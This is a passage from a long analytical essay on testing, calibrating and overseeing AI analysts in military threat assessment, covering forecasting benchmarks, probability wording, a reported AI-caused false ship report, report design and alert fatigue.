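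It held fairly well within one kind of task and less well across tasks. GPT-5's average error was 0.11 on questions from the same set and 0.26 on questions from a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were 0.08 and 0.12. For most models, the order of phrases by confidence was similar from task to task, partly because sentences with no hedge usually ranked highest. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the correlation between rankings for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

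An agency that has worked out what an AI analyst's "likely" means in cargo reports should therefore not assume that it means the same in reports on troop movements. The study also defined confidence as consistency, so an analyst's wording could match its confidence perfectly even if it made the same false claim every time.

Models also assign different probabilities to these words than people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions meant and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the words in the right order but mostly gave them higher numbers. For "possible", models averaged about 51 percent and people 37 percent. USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026) reports a similar gap for "likely", 80 percent for chatbots and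 65 percent for people. So if an AI analyst writes that an attack is "unlikely", readers will tend to assume a lower risk than the model's own number.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number the word meant. GPT-5.5's second number differed from the original by 4.5 points on average. The small model Mistral-7B was off by 27 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. Asking for an explanation made most answers steadier, but it led another small model, GPT-5.4 nano, to give "impossible" a probability of 50 percent in some trials and 90 percent in at least one. Such errors are a risk for agencies that choose small models because they run on secure local computers.

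### Forecasting against people

AI forecasts have improved quickly. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports that the best model the institute had tested, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101. Superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records, did better, at 0.081. That gap has since closed. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments between teams of ten leading bots and ten professional forecasters, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores. A score of zero means a draw, and a negative score means that the people did better.

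| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The difference between the teams in the last two tournaments was not statistically significant, though people still took the top four individual places in the summer. In small samples from the spring, Metaculus found that the bots did better than people on numerical questions but worse on yes-or-no questions, which are closer to threat flags.

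A second benchmark, ForecastBench, gives a similar result. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute cautioned that it had last collected the human forecasts in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those forecasters worked largely alone, and that the questions included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection to the questions is a good one.

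A more important objection for threat assessment is that a system can score well on some ForecastBench questions by staying close to a prediction market's price. The systems can see this price, which already combines many people's estimates. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated in August that 442 entrants had scored worse than the price they were given, and that none had beaten it after a correction for the number of entrants. No market exists on whether a particular ship is carrying centrifuge parts, so a good score on these questions may not show that a system can estimate that probability well.

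Tests on past crises also have a weakness, because a model may have learned the outcome in training. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome doesn't reliably fix this. It also cites a study in which models changed their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, when new evidence arrived. An AI analyst with that fault could still rate a threat as 60 percent likely after inspectors had found an innocent explanation.

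Asking several models is a weaker check than it seems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If the models are about equally accurate, averaging their three forecasts would reduce the mean squared error by only about 15 percent, compared with two-thirds if their errors were independent. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

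Current AI systems seem to be close to the best human forecasters on public questions that resolve within months. This is a good reason to try them as analysts, but it is much weaker evidence about how they perform on secret, one-off cases where someone is trying to deceive them.

### Correcting a probability, or declining to give one

If an AI analyst is consistently overconfident, engineers can correct its probabilities. A common method, Platt scaling, multiplies the logarithm of the odds by one constant and adds another, choosing both to fit the outcomes of past cases. If the constants are one half and zero, the corrected odds are the square root of the original odds, so a forecast of 99 percent, or 99 to 1, becomes about 10 to 1, or 91 percent. A fair comparison with human forecasters should correct their forecasts in the same way. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims about AI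 forecasters, mentions a system that beat a human crowd only after Platt scaling, which nobody had applied to the crowd's forecasts.

The system can also pass a case to a person instead of deciding, which is called abstention or the reject option. In an earlier example, a response prevented 99 units of harm if the threat was real and caused 101 if it wasn't. If the labour and delay of a human review count as 10 units of harm, the system should respond when the probability of a real threat is above about 90 percent, dismiss the case when it is below about 10 percent, and refer everything in between. Testers need to count the referrals, because a system can improve its score by referring the hard cases. Abstaining has the same effect as doing nothing when missiles may be in flight and nobody has time for a review.

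Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose a cargo can be labeled civilian, dual-use or weapons. Engineers take 99 past cargoes with known labels, look up the probability the model gave the correct label for each, and find the highest level that at least 95 of those probabilities reached, say 15 percent. For a new cargo, the system lists every label with a probability of at least 15 percent. If the model gives civilian 60 percent, dual-use 30 and weapons 10, the system lists civilian and dual-use. The list will contain the right label at least 95 percent of the time if new cargoes resemble the old ones.

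That guarantee is an average over all cargoes. If only 2 percent of them are weapons parts, the system could omit the weapons label from every weapons cargo and still meet the guarantee. Engineers can set a separate guarantee for weapons cargoes, but a 95 percent guarantee requires at least 19 known examples. With fewer, the system can meet it only by putting "weapons" on every list, and the label then gives the officer no information.

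All three methods assume that the future will resemble the past, but adversaries have good reason to change their behavior. Smugglers who learn that odd routes attract attention will switch to ordinary ones. Cargoes that the system rates at 5 percent may then carry contraband 20 percent of the time, even though the lower figure still matches the old cases. The system may also fail to abstain, because the new shipments look normal. For an event that has never occurred, such as a large nuclear attack, engineers have no past cases at all. They can only apply a correction measured on other subjects, such as elections, and hope that the model is equally overconfident about missiles.

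### A thousand quiet days

Suppose an AI analyst has run for 1,000 days, nearly three years, without a false alarm. By the rule of three, used earlier for random border searches, that record is still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate as high as about 3 false alarms per 1,000 days, or roughly one a year. At that rate, the chance of 1,000 days without a false alarm is 0.997^1000, or about 5 percent.

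Ruling out a rate above one false alarm in ten years would take about 30 years without a false alarm. No AI model stays in service that long, and a new version may behave differently, so the count should start again with each replacement. If the agency changes models every six months, a model that raises no false alarms in that time rules out only rates above about six a year. Engineers can speed up the test by running the new version on stored data from earlier years, as long as the model was not trained on that data.

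A system that never flags anything would also pass this test, so the same agency needs to look for misses.

### Looking for misses

In shadow running, the AI analyst works on live data alongside the existing staff, but its flags don't go to anyone who could act on them. Because the system records its forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, it can't have learned the answers in advance. Investigators then examine cases where the system and the staff disagreed. Suppose the staff found 40 real threats and the system found 30, including 24 of the same ones. If they detect threats independently, the total is about 40 × 30 / 24, or 50. Together they found 46, which leaves about four that neither found. If they rely on the same clues, they missed more than that, and shadow running alone won't reveal those threats.

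Testers can insert cases whose answers they already know, such as a forged manifest or an altered image. If the system detects all of 300 such cases, its miss rate for cases like these is probably below 1 percent. This method covers only threats that the testers have imagined, and a model may detect the test forgeries by a quirk that real smugglers' papers don't have. Each test case needs a marker that keeps it from reaching commanders, because in 1979 test data on NORAD's screens was mistaken for a real attack.

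Dismissed flags are worth reviewing months later, when more evidence has come in. If staff dismissed 10,000 flags in a year and reviewers find no real threats in a random sample of 300, the 10,000 could still include up to about 100 real threats. This review can only find threats that the system flagged. To find some of the threats it never flagged, investigators can look up the score it gave a smuggler's shipment whenever a tip-off leads to one.

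A log of threshold changes should record the old and new settings, the date, the reason and who approved the change. For an AI analyst, it should also record new model versions, rewritten prompts and changes to the documents it receives, since any of these can alter the number of flags while the official threshold stays the same. If flags fall by half in March, the log helps investigators work out whether there were fewer threats or the system became less sensitive. They can then run known threats through the old and new versions and count how many the new one misses.

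### The Pentagon's oversight office

This work needs staff. In the US Defense Department, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer oversees "Responsible AI", the department's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The job of the officer's Responsible AI Division included testing and monitoring AI systems, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026. The department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts that month.

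According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the auditors also found that the council coordinating the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were incomplete. GAO also surveyed ten military services and agencies about one AI system each, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

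The ten systems are not a representative sample, and the services do much of their own testing, so these systems may have been tested even though the central office is half-empty. Two of the survey answers are still worrying for intelligence work. The Marine Corps replied that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, which would hold much of the material an AI analyst processes. The Air Force replied that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency, which can make it harder to tell why a probability is wrong. The department agreed to GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage.

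### Signs of a failing system

An agency can watch for several warning signs without waiting for a disaster:

- The AI analyst gives a very different probability when somebody rewords the question or submits the same document again.
- Nearly all its forecasts use a few favourite numbers, such as 5, 50 and 95 percent.
- Its probability hardly moves when strong new evidence arrives, or jumps when a second report merely repeats the first.
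- The number of flags changes sharply after a software update, although nothing else has changed.
- The system detects nearly all the injected test cases, but investigators keep learning of real threats from other sources.
- Reviewers approve almost every flag within seconds, or dismiss almost every one.
- Managers quote one accuracy figure for all subjects and can't give the results for forecasts above 95 percent or below 5 percent.
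- Nobody can say when the threshold last changed, or what happened to the cases that the system declined to judge.

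## Writing the threat report

The commander usually sees only an AI analyst's report, however well calibrated the analyst is. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false report about a Chinese ship nearly led to an armed boarding. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

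An analyst in US special operations asked a chatbot about the cargo manifest of a ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence from government databases and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn that conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated across the military. Commanders planned to intercept the ship. Officials looked harder at the report only just before the operation, and found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

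All of this comes from people CNN did not name, and some details have fewer sources than others. According to the CNN passage quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), four people described the plan to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about a war is a guess about how China would have reacted, and nobody can now test it. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the command involved, declined to comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government one.

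Other outlets repeated the story within a day, but they were relying on CNN, so their agreement does not confirm it. Similarly, the four matching screens in November 1979 did not confirm an attack.

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then wrote to the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they wanted inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to investigate the ship incident and a missile strike in Minab, Iran. They also asked whether other serious failures had been kept secret, and called for the findings to be more public. Their letter cites press reports and refers only to a "potential" AI hallucination, so it isn't independent confirmation either. Neither the Pentagon nor an inspector general appears to have published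 findings on the ship incident since.

A realistic aim for a threat report is to let the reader find errors before acting on it. The senators wrote that strong standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", but no procedure can prevent every error, whether by AI or by people.

The ship report seems to have done the opposite. Ynet says it used a format that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. When people wrote every report, a proper format was at least weak evidence that a trained analyst had spent some hours with the sources. A language model can produce the same format in seconds from a wrong guess, so readers now need other reasons to trust the contents.

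### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Analysts had trouble conveying uncertainty long before they used chatbots. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the CIA's national estimates for much of the 1950s and 1960s, described a well-known example in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. In March 1951 his office wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their figures ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent.

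The board members had all agreed to the sentence without agreeing on the forecast. If a response had required a probability of at least 50 percent, half of the board might have favoured it and half opposed it. Kent proposed giving each term a fixed meaning, so that "probable", for example, would mean 75 percent, give or take about 12 percentage points. Colleagues he called poets resisted because they thought numbers would make the estimates look more exact than the evidence allowed.

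Official standards now do much of what Kent wanted. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets the rules for analytic reports, and its 2015 version gives two sets of approved terms. In Britain, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, an official in the Cabinet Office, issues a scale called the probability yardstick.

| ICD 203 terms | Range | UK yardstick terms | Approximate range |
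|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
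| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The British scale leaves gaps between its ranges, so analysts don't have to argue over whether a threat is at 77 or 78 percent. The two scales also differ enough to mislead an ally. A British "realistic possibility" can mean 42 percent, which an American analyst would call "unlikely".

Some of the bands are too wide for the decisions that depend on them. In an earlier example, a commander who could take a quiet precaution needed a probability of about 72 percent before ordering a public alert. "Likely" covers everything from 55 to 80 percent, so that commander could not tell from the word alone whether to order the alert.

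These scales measure likelihood, which is how probable the threat is. Analytic confidence is how solid the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate are. A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and anyone can say so with high confidence. If a coin has either two heads or two tails and nobody knows which, the chance of heads is still 50 percent, but one look at the coin would change it to 0 or 100 percent.

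Confidence therefore matters most for deciding whether to look further, and the cost rule can be used to calculate the value of looking. Suppose a report gives a 20 percent probability that a ship carries weapons parts. That is too low to justify the earlier response, which prevents 99 units of harm if the ship carries them and causes 101 if it doesn't. A translator's reading has a one-in-three chance of raising the probability to 60 percent and a two-in-three chance of reducing it to zero. At 60 percent, the response would gain 19 units on average, so consulting the translator is worth about 6 units. If the 20 percent came from years of inspections on the same route, no quick check would be worth as much.

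Confidence and likelihood are easy to mix up because of the everyday meaning of "confidence". "We have low confidence that the ship is carrying weapons parts" could mean that it probably isn't, or that the evidence is thin. ICD 203 therefore forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The CIA combined them in a public statement in January 2025, assessing "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was more likely than a natural one. A reader can't tell whether the agency thought a research-related origin was slightly or much more likely.

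Professionals also confuse probability with confidence. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel tested 41 intelligence analysts and several hundred other people for a 2023 paper in the journal *Risk Analysis*. They asked participants for a best estimate, a lower bound and an upper bound for statements that combined probability terms with confidence terms. Lower confidence should mainly have widened the gap between the bounds, but in both groups the confidence term did more to move the whole estimate up or down.

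A reader can also discount a weakness that the analyst has already taken into account. If an analyst lowers a probability from 40 to 20 percent because the evidence is thin, and the commander lowers it again on seeing "low confidence", the threat may get too little attention.

In a 2018 paper, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser proposed dividing confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable analysts could disagree about the probability, and how much new information might change it. In their experiments, each part had its own effect on how national security professionals judged a decision. The third part is the most useful to someone deciding whether to wait an hour, but a rating of only "low", "moderate" or "high" leaves it out.

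### Words against numbers

Official definitions help only if readers use them, and experiments suggest that most don't. In a 1970s study that the CIA veteran Richards Heuer later made famous, 23 NATO officers who regularly read intelligence reports assigned percentages to sentences that were identical except for the probability phrase. They mostly agreed on "better than even" but differed widely on many of the other phrases.

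In 2019, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested how people interpret the ICD 203 scale. They showed 924 people statements containing its terms and asked what probability each statement conveyed. One group saw only the words, a second could click to open the official table, a third could move the mouse over a term to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in the text, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". With words alone, 32 percent of the interpretations matched the standard. Putting ranges in the text raised that to 66 percent, while the table and the mouse-over brought no substantial improvement. Printing the scale on the inside cover of each report therefore probably does little to help readers interpret the terms correctly.

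The same thing happens in other languages. David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. People read the probability terms as closer to 50 percent than the panel had intended. If the same is true of threat reports, readers will think a "very unlikely" threat is more probable than the analyst meant, and a "very likely" one less probable. In the study, printing a numerical range next to the term reduced the error.

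Many intelligence officials have resisted stating probabilities as numbers because they fear that a precise figure will make decision-makers rash. Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in 2017 with survey experiments on national security professionals. Participants considered hypothetical risky operations, and some read the chances of success in words while others read them in numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support the risky action and more open to gathering further information. The participants faced no real crisis and had no superior officer in the room, but the results are evidence against that fear.

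The same research found that using numbers made participants more overconfident when they estimated probabilities themselves, and the weakest forecasters were affected most. An organisation should therefore worry more about who or what produces the number than about who reads it. If the analyst is an AI, the organisation should test its calibration before printing its percentages.

There are other arguments for words. An analyst with one blurred photograph may have no basis for choosing between 30 and 40 percent. Some readers handle percentages badly. Words can also convey which way the evidence points, but this can sway decisions. In an experiment by Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun, about nine in ten people recommended a medical treatment that had "some possibility" of helping. Only about a third did so when it was "quite uncertain" that it would help, though people gave the two phrases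 about the same probability. A threat report could push a commander towards or away from a raid in the same way, without the writer noticing.

Mandeep Dhami and David Mandel weighed these arguments in a 2021 review, *Words or Numbers?*, and favored numbers. They argued that training can reduce the problems with numbers, while words are inherently vague. There is evidence that analysts can use numbers well. Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts worked with numerical probabilities. The forecasts were well calibrated, and most of the errors came from being too cautious. Friedman and colleagues examined nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament and found that rounding them to a few verbal categories made them less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters.

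Analysts can mostly answer the objection about false precision by giving a range in the same sentence as the claim. An analyst who writes "unlikely (20–35%)" shows that they can't choose between 20 and 35 percent, but still rules out the 80 percent that one of Kent's colleagues had in mind.

### What an AI-written report needs

ICD 203 already requires analysts to describe their sources, explain uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and consider alternatives. A fixed set of fields makes it easier to see when one of these is missing, and also helps when units use different software. Officials cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* say American efforts to adopt AI are decentralised, with different tools under different orders and safety standards.

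The first field is the claim, broken into parts that someone could check. "The ship is carrying parts for a weapons programme" combines at least three: the listed goods are on board, they are what the analyst thinks they are, and the buyer is a weapons programme. If each part is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the whole claim is only 51 percent likely, which is hard to see when a model writes the claim as one sentence.

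The report then gives a probability range and a confidence level, with the reason for that level. A commander who reads "low confidence, because the conclusion depends on one word in a machine translation" has a better idea of whom to call than one who reads only "low confidence."

Each source needs the date when somebody last observed what it describes, because the file's own date can be much later. For example, in late February 2026 an American missile hit a school in Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed, while Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, puts the total at more than 150 deaths. According to Military Times, people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information,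 which did not show the school. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, says the two central failures were a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that did not share data.

The strike and the heavy loss of life are established, but AI's part in the strike is much less clear. The senators' letter cites reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people instead. The account of the outdated data comes from unnamed people, though more than one news organisation has reported something like it. No public evidence shows whether AI selected the school. Lawmakers asked whether a person had verified the target, and were still waiting for an official explanation at the time of the Military Times report.

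Showing the age of the information could have helped someone catch the mistake, whoever or whatever made it. If 2 percent of the buildings on a target list change use each year, about 18 percent of the labels that were right ten years ago are wrong now, even if somebody copied them into a new file this morning. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to *The Washington Post*. No staff could investigate that many labels from scratch in a day, but software can put the oldest ones at the top of a list.

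A report by an AI analyst also has to separate what the model read from what it inferred. The model can attach a source passage to each factual statement, and ordinary software can check that the passage exists. A person still has to judge whether the passage supports the statement, starting with the few statements the conclusion depends on. The model's account of its reasoning may be wrong, so engineers can also remove one source at a time and rerun the analysis. If the conclusion stays the same without the intercept that supposedly proved it, the model did not base the conclusion on that intercept.

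Rival explanations belong in the report because evidence that fits all of them equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it doesn't favor any of them. For example, cigarette smugglers also use false names on shipping forms, and they far outnumber nuclear smugglers, so a false name is weaker evidence of nuclear smuggling than it may seem.

The report should then say which check would settle the matter soonest, how long it would take, and how each result would change the probability. This field might have made the most difference in the ship case, where no one looked more closely until the operation was about to begin.

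The last field lists actions that the evidence can't support. Analysts can fill it in without recommending a course of action, though some will object that it strays into policy, and Kent himself wanted analysts to keep some distance from the people they served. If the commander has already set a threshold of 90 percent for boarding a foreign ship, the analyst need only point out that the evidence falls short of it.

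A duty officer with four minutes can't read eight fields. For missile warning, the report has to be cut to a spoken version that still includes the probability, any sensor that should have detected something and hasn't, and the time of the next reading. A worse problem is that a language model can fill in a form with false entries as fluently as it can write a false finding, so some entries should not come from the model. Software can take the dates from the original records, and a named person can confirm the proposed check and sign for it.

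### The ship report, written twice

The text of the real report is not public. The two versions below are illustrations, and every detail about the manifest, the intercept, the companies and the dates is invented. A flat finding might have read:

> A Chinese vessel in the Middle East is transporting components for a nuclear weapons programme. Open-source reporting and signals intelligence support this assessment.

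Both sentences sound professional. The second seems to offer two independent confirmations, but it doesn't mention that neither source refers to nuclear weapons. A better report on the same invented evidence would look like this:

| Field | Entry (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Claim and likelihood | There is about an 18 percent chance (range 7–32%) that the ship is carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. |
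| Analytic confidence | Low. The estimate depends on one ambiguous term in a machine translation, and a translator could change it within minutes. |
| Sources and their age | Cargo manifest, 9 days old. Intercepted call naming a company similar to the buyer, 14 months old. Trade directory entry for the buyer, last verified 3 years ago. |
| Read in the sources | The manifest lists 40 crates of "separators" or "centrifuges". The caller discussed a late payment. |
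| Inferred by the AI model | That the crates hold uranium centrifuge parts. That the company in the call is the buyer. No source mentions a weapons programme. |
| Rival explanations | Dairy equipment. Laboratory or medical centrifuges. A false manifest hiding unrelated contraband. |
| Fastest useful check | A translator reads the original manifest (10 minutes). If the term means dairy separators, the probability falls to about 1 percent. If it means uranium centrifuges, it rises to about 30 percent. |
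| Actions the evidence can't support | Boarding or diverting the ship, or sending armed aircraft towards it. |
| Use of AI and review | A chatbot identified the cargo and drafted this report. No person has yet checked the identification. |

The 18 percent comes from the centrifuge example in the previous section, which uses guesses of 60 percent for the term and 30 percent for the buyer. The range comes from varying those guesses. Lowering them to 40 and 15 percent gives about 7 percent, and raising them to 80 and 40 percent gives about 32 percent.

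In this version, even the translator's more alarming answer would leave the probability near 30 percent. In the earlier table, a response with a one-in-a-hundred chance of escalating required a probability of about 91 percent, so a boarding would need much more evidence than the translation could provide. A commander could learn that from the report before any aircraft took off.

If the cargo really were centrifuge parts, the second version would lead to slower action than the flat finding, and the ship might reach port while analysts worked through their checks. That risk is a reason to start the ten-minute check at once, but the report should still include the 18 percent.

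### Keeping the caveats attached

Few senior people read a full report. Most read a summary, or a summary of the summary, and the writer of each has a reason to shorten it. The illustrative report could lose its uncertainty in three steps.

| Document | Wording |
|---|---|
| Full report | About an 18 percent chance (7–32%) of parts for a weapons programme; low confidence |
| Morning summary | Ship may be carrying nuclear components (low confidence) |
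| Commander's slide | Possible nuclear components on board |
| Message to the boarding team | Ship carrying nuclear components |

Only the last step is plainly false, but the damage began when "may" replaced the number. "May" fits any probability from 1 to 99 percent, so nobody further along could restore the original figure. If each rewriting has a 90 percent chance of keeping a caveat, the caveat has only a 59 percent chance of surviving five rewritings.

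Governments have removed caveats from threat reports without AI. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies produced a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons and a public paper drawn from it. In the estimate they wrote "we judge" that Iraq had continued its weapons programmes, but in the public paper they stated this as fact. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. Lord Butler found a similar fault in the British government's dossier, which did not make clear how limited the intelligence was.

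Coverage of the Chinese ship also changed in the retelling. CNN reported that officials examined an analyst's report and found that AI had helped generate it. The Jerusalem Post wrote that a special operations analyst made that discovery, a small error that credits the person who wrote the faulty report with finding the fault.

Language models can make the problem worse. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries written by ten models with the original scientific papers. Several of the models turned limited findings into broader claims in 26 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies tended to make them overgeneralize more. Newer models may do better, and results may differ for intelligence reports, so an agency should run the same comparison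 on its own summaries.

The simplest way to keep the probability from getting lost is to put it in the sentence that makes the claim, because people copy sentences. Wintle's experiment supports this, since readers used the ranges in the text and mostly ignored the ones they had to look up. The confidence level is harder to protect because ICD 203 requires it to go in a separate sentence, which a hurried editor can cut without leaving a visible gap. An agency can address this by starting each report with an approved two-sentence summary that others may copy only in full. The first sentence gives the likelihood, and the second gives the confidence level and the reason for it. For the ship, the summary could read: "There is about an 18 percent chance (7–32%) that the ship is carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Confidence is low because a translator has not yet checked the key term."

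Software can enforce part of this. It can store the probability, the age of the oldest important source and the words "no human check yet" as data attached to the claim, display them wherever the claim appears, and block forwarding of any version without them. This fails when somebody reads the claim aloud or types it into a chat, so the agency should also test the whole chain. Staff can send a report clearly marked as an exercise through the usual summaries, then ask the final recipients how probable the threat is. If the report gave 18 percent and the recipients answer 70, the summaries need fixing.

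A correction has to reach everyone the original claim reached. If three other offices have cited a false report, a later analyst, or a chatbot searching the same database, may find four documents that appear to agree. Each report therefore needs a record of who received it and which later reports relied on it. If the report turns out to be wrong, the system can then mark every copy and notify anyone who has already begun to act on it.

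## Keeping operators attentive without making them credulous

An officer who has dismissed fifty other reports since the shift began may dismiss a careful one too. This is alert fatigue, a decline in attention and response among people who receive many alerts of little value. An officer who has often seen the system be right may instead think that checking the report is a waste of time, which is automation bias. A manager who tries to correct one problem can easily cause the other, because ordering staff to take every alert seriously makes them more credulous, and constantly reminding them of the machine's mistakes makes them more dismissive.

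### Compliance and reliance

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Joachim Meyer distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means relaxing when it is silent.

An operator's compliance with alarms should depend on the system's precision, and their reliance on its silence should depend on how often silence means safety. The border detector in the earlier worked example was right on about one flag in a thousand, but its silence was wrong for only about one traveller in 100 million. An officer should therefore trust its silence almost completely but never act on its alarms without a second check.

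False alarms can weaken people's trust in a system's all-clears as well as its alarms, possibly because people notice false alarms more easily than misses. In a laboratory study, sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3. Before each image, they saw a red cue for "target" or a green cue for "no target". In two of the groups, the green cue was right 90 percent of the time. In one of these, the red cue was right 95 percent of the time, and students became less inclined to report a target after a green cue. In the other, the red cue was right only 75 percent of the time, and the green cue had no clear effect on students' decisions, although it was just as reliable. A less reliable green cue, however, did not change how students reacted to the red one.

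When the stakes are high, false alarms may make people check more. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, found that in a high-risk condition, people whose system gave frequent false alarms re-checked more often, after silence as well as after alarms. Re-checking is safer than ignoring the system, but it takes time that a busy operator may not have.

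### What hospitals have learned from their alerts

Hospitals have unusually good data on alert fatigue because their software records each alert and what the clinician did next. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies of warnings about dangerous drug combinations. They estimated that clinicians override about 80 percent of these warnings, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55 to 96 percent. Only five of the studies examined patient outcomes.

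Operators can override an alert and still follow its advice. At a Saudi hospital studied in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023), physicians overrode 92 percent of 7,098 alerts. For a third of the overrides, they said they would monitor the patient as recommended, and for another 27 percent, they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. Some may have picked whichever reason was quickest to click. Still, a manager who saw only the override rate would think physicians were ignoring nearly every alert.

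In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a working definition of alert fatigue. They recommend looking for a significant, lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. Warning centres could do the same if they measure the baseline before alert fatigue sets in.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Their responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, contrary to the usual explanation that alert fatigue comes from growing numb to an alert seen many times. Instead, clinicians were less likely to accept reminders when more arrived together and when more were repeats. With each additional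 reminder per visit, they were 30 percent less likely to accept any given one. If that effect compounds, three extra reminders cut acceptance to about a third of its original level. The comparison is between clinicians, so those who received many reminders may have differed in other ways too.

Better software helps, but less than its buyers may hope. The Epic Sepsis Model looks for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that in an outside test in 2021, the model caught only 33 percent of cases, and 12 percent of its alerts were correct.

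Those figures describe the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, 13 to 26 percent of flagged encounters involved sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old version. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours.

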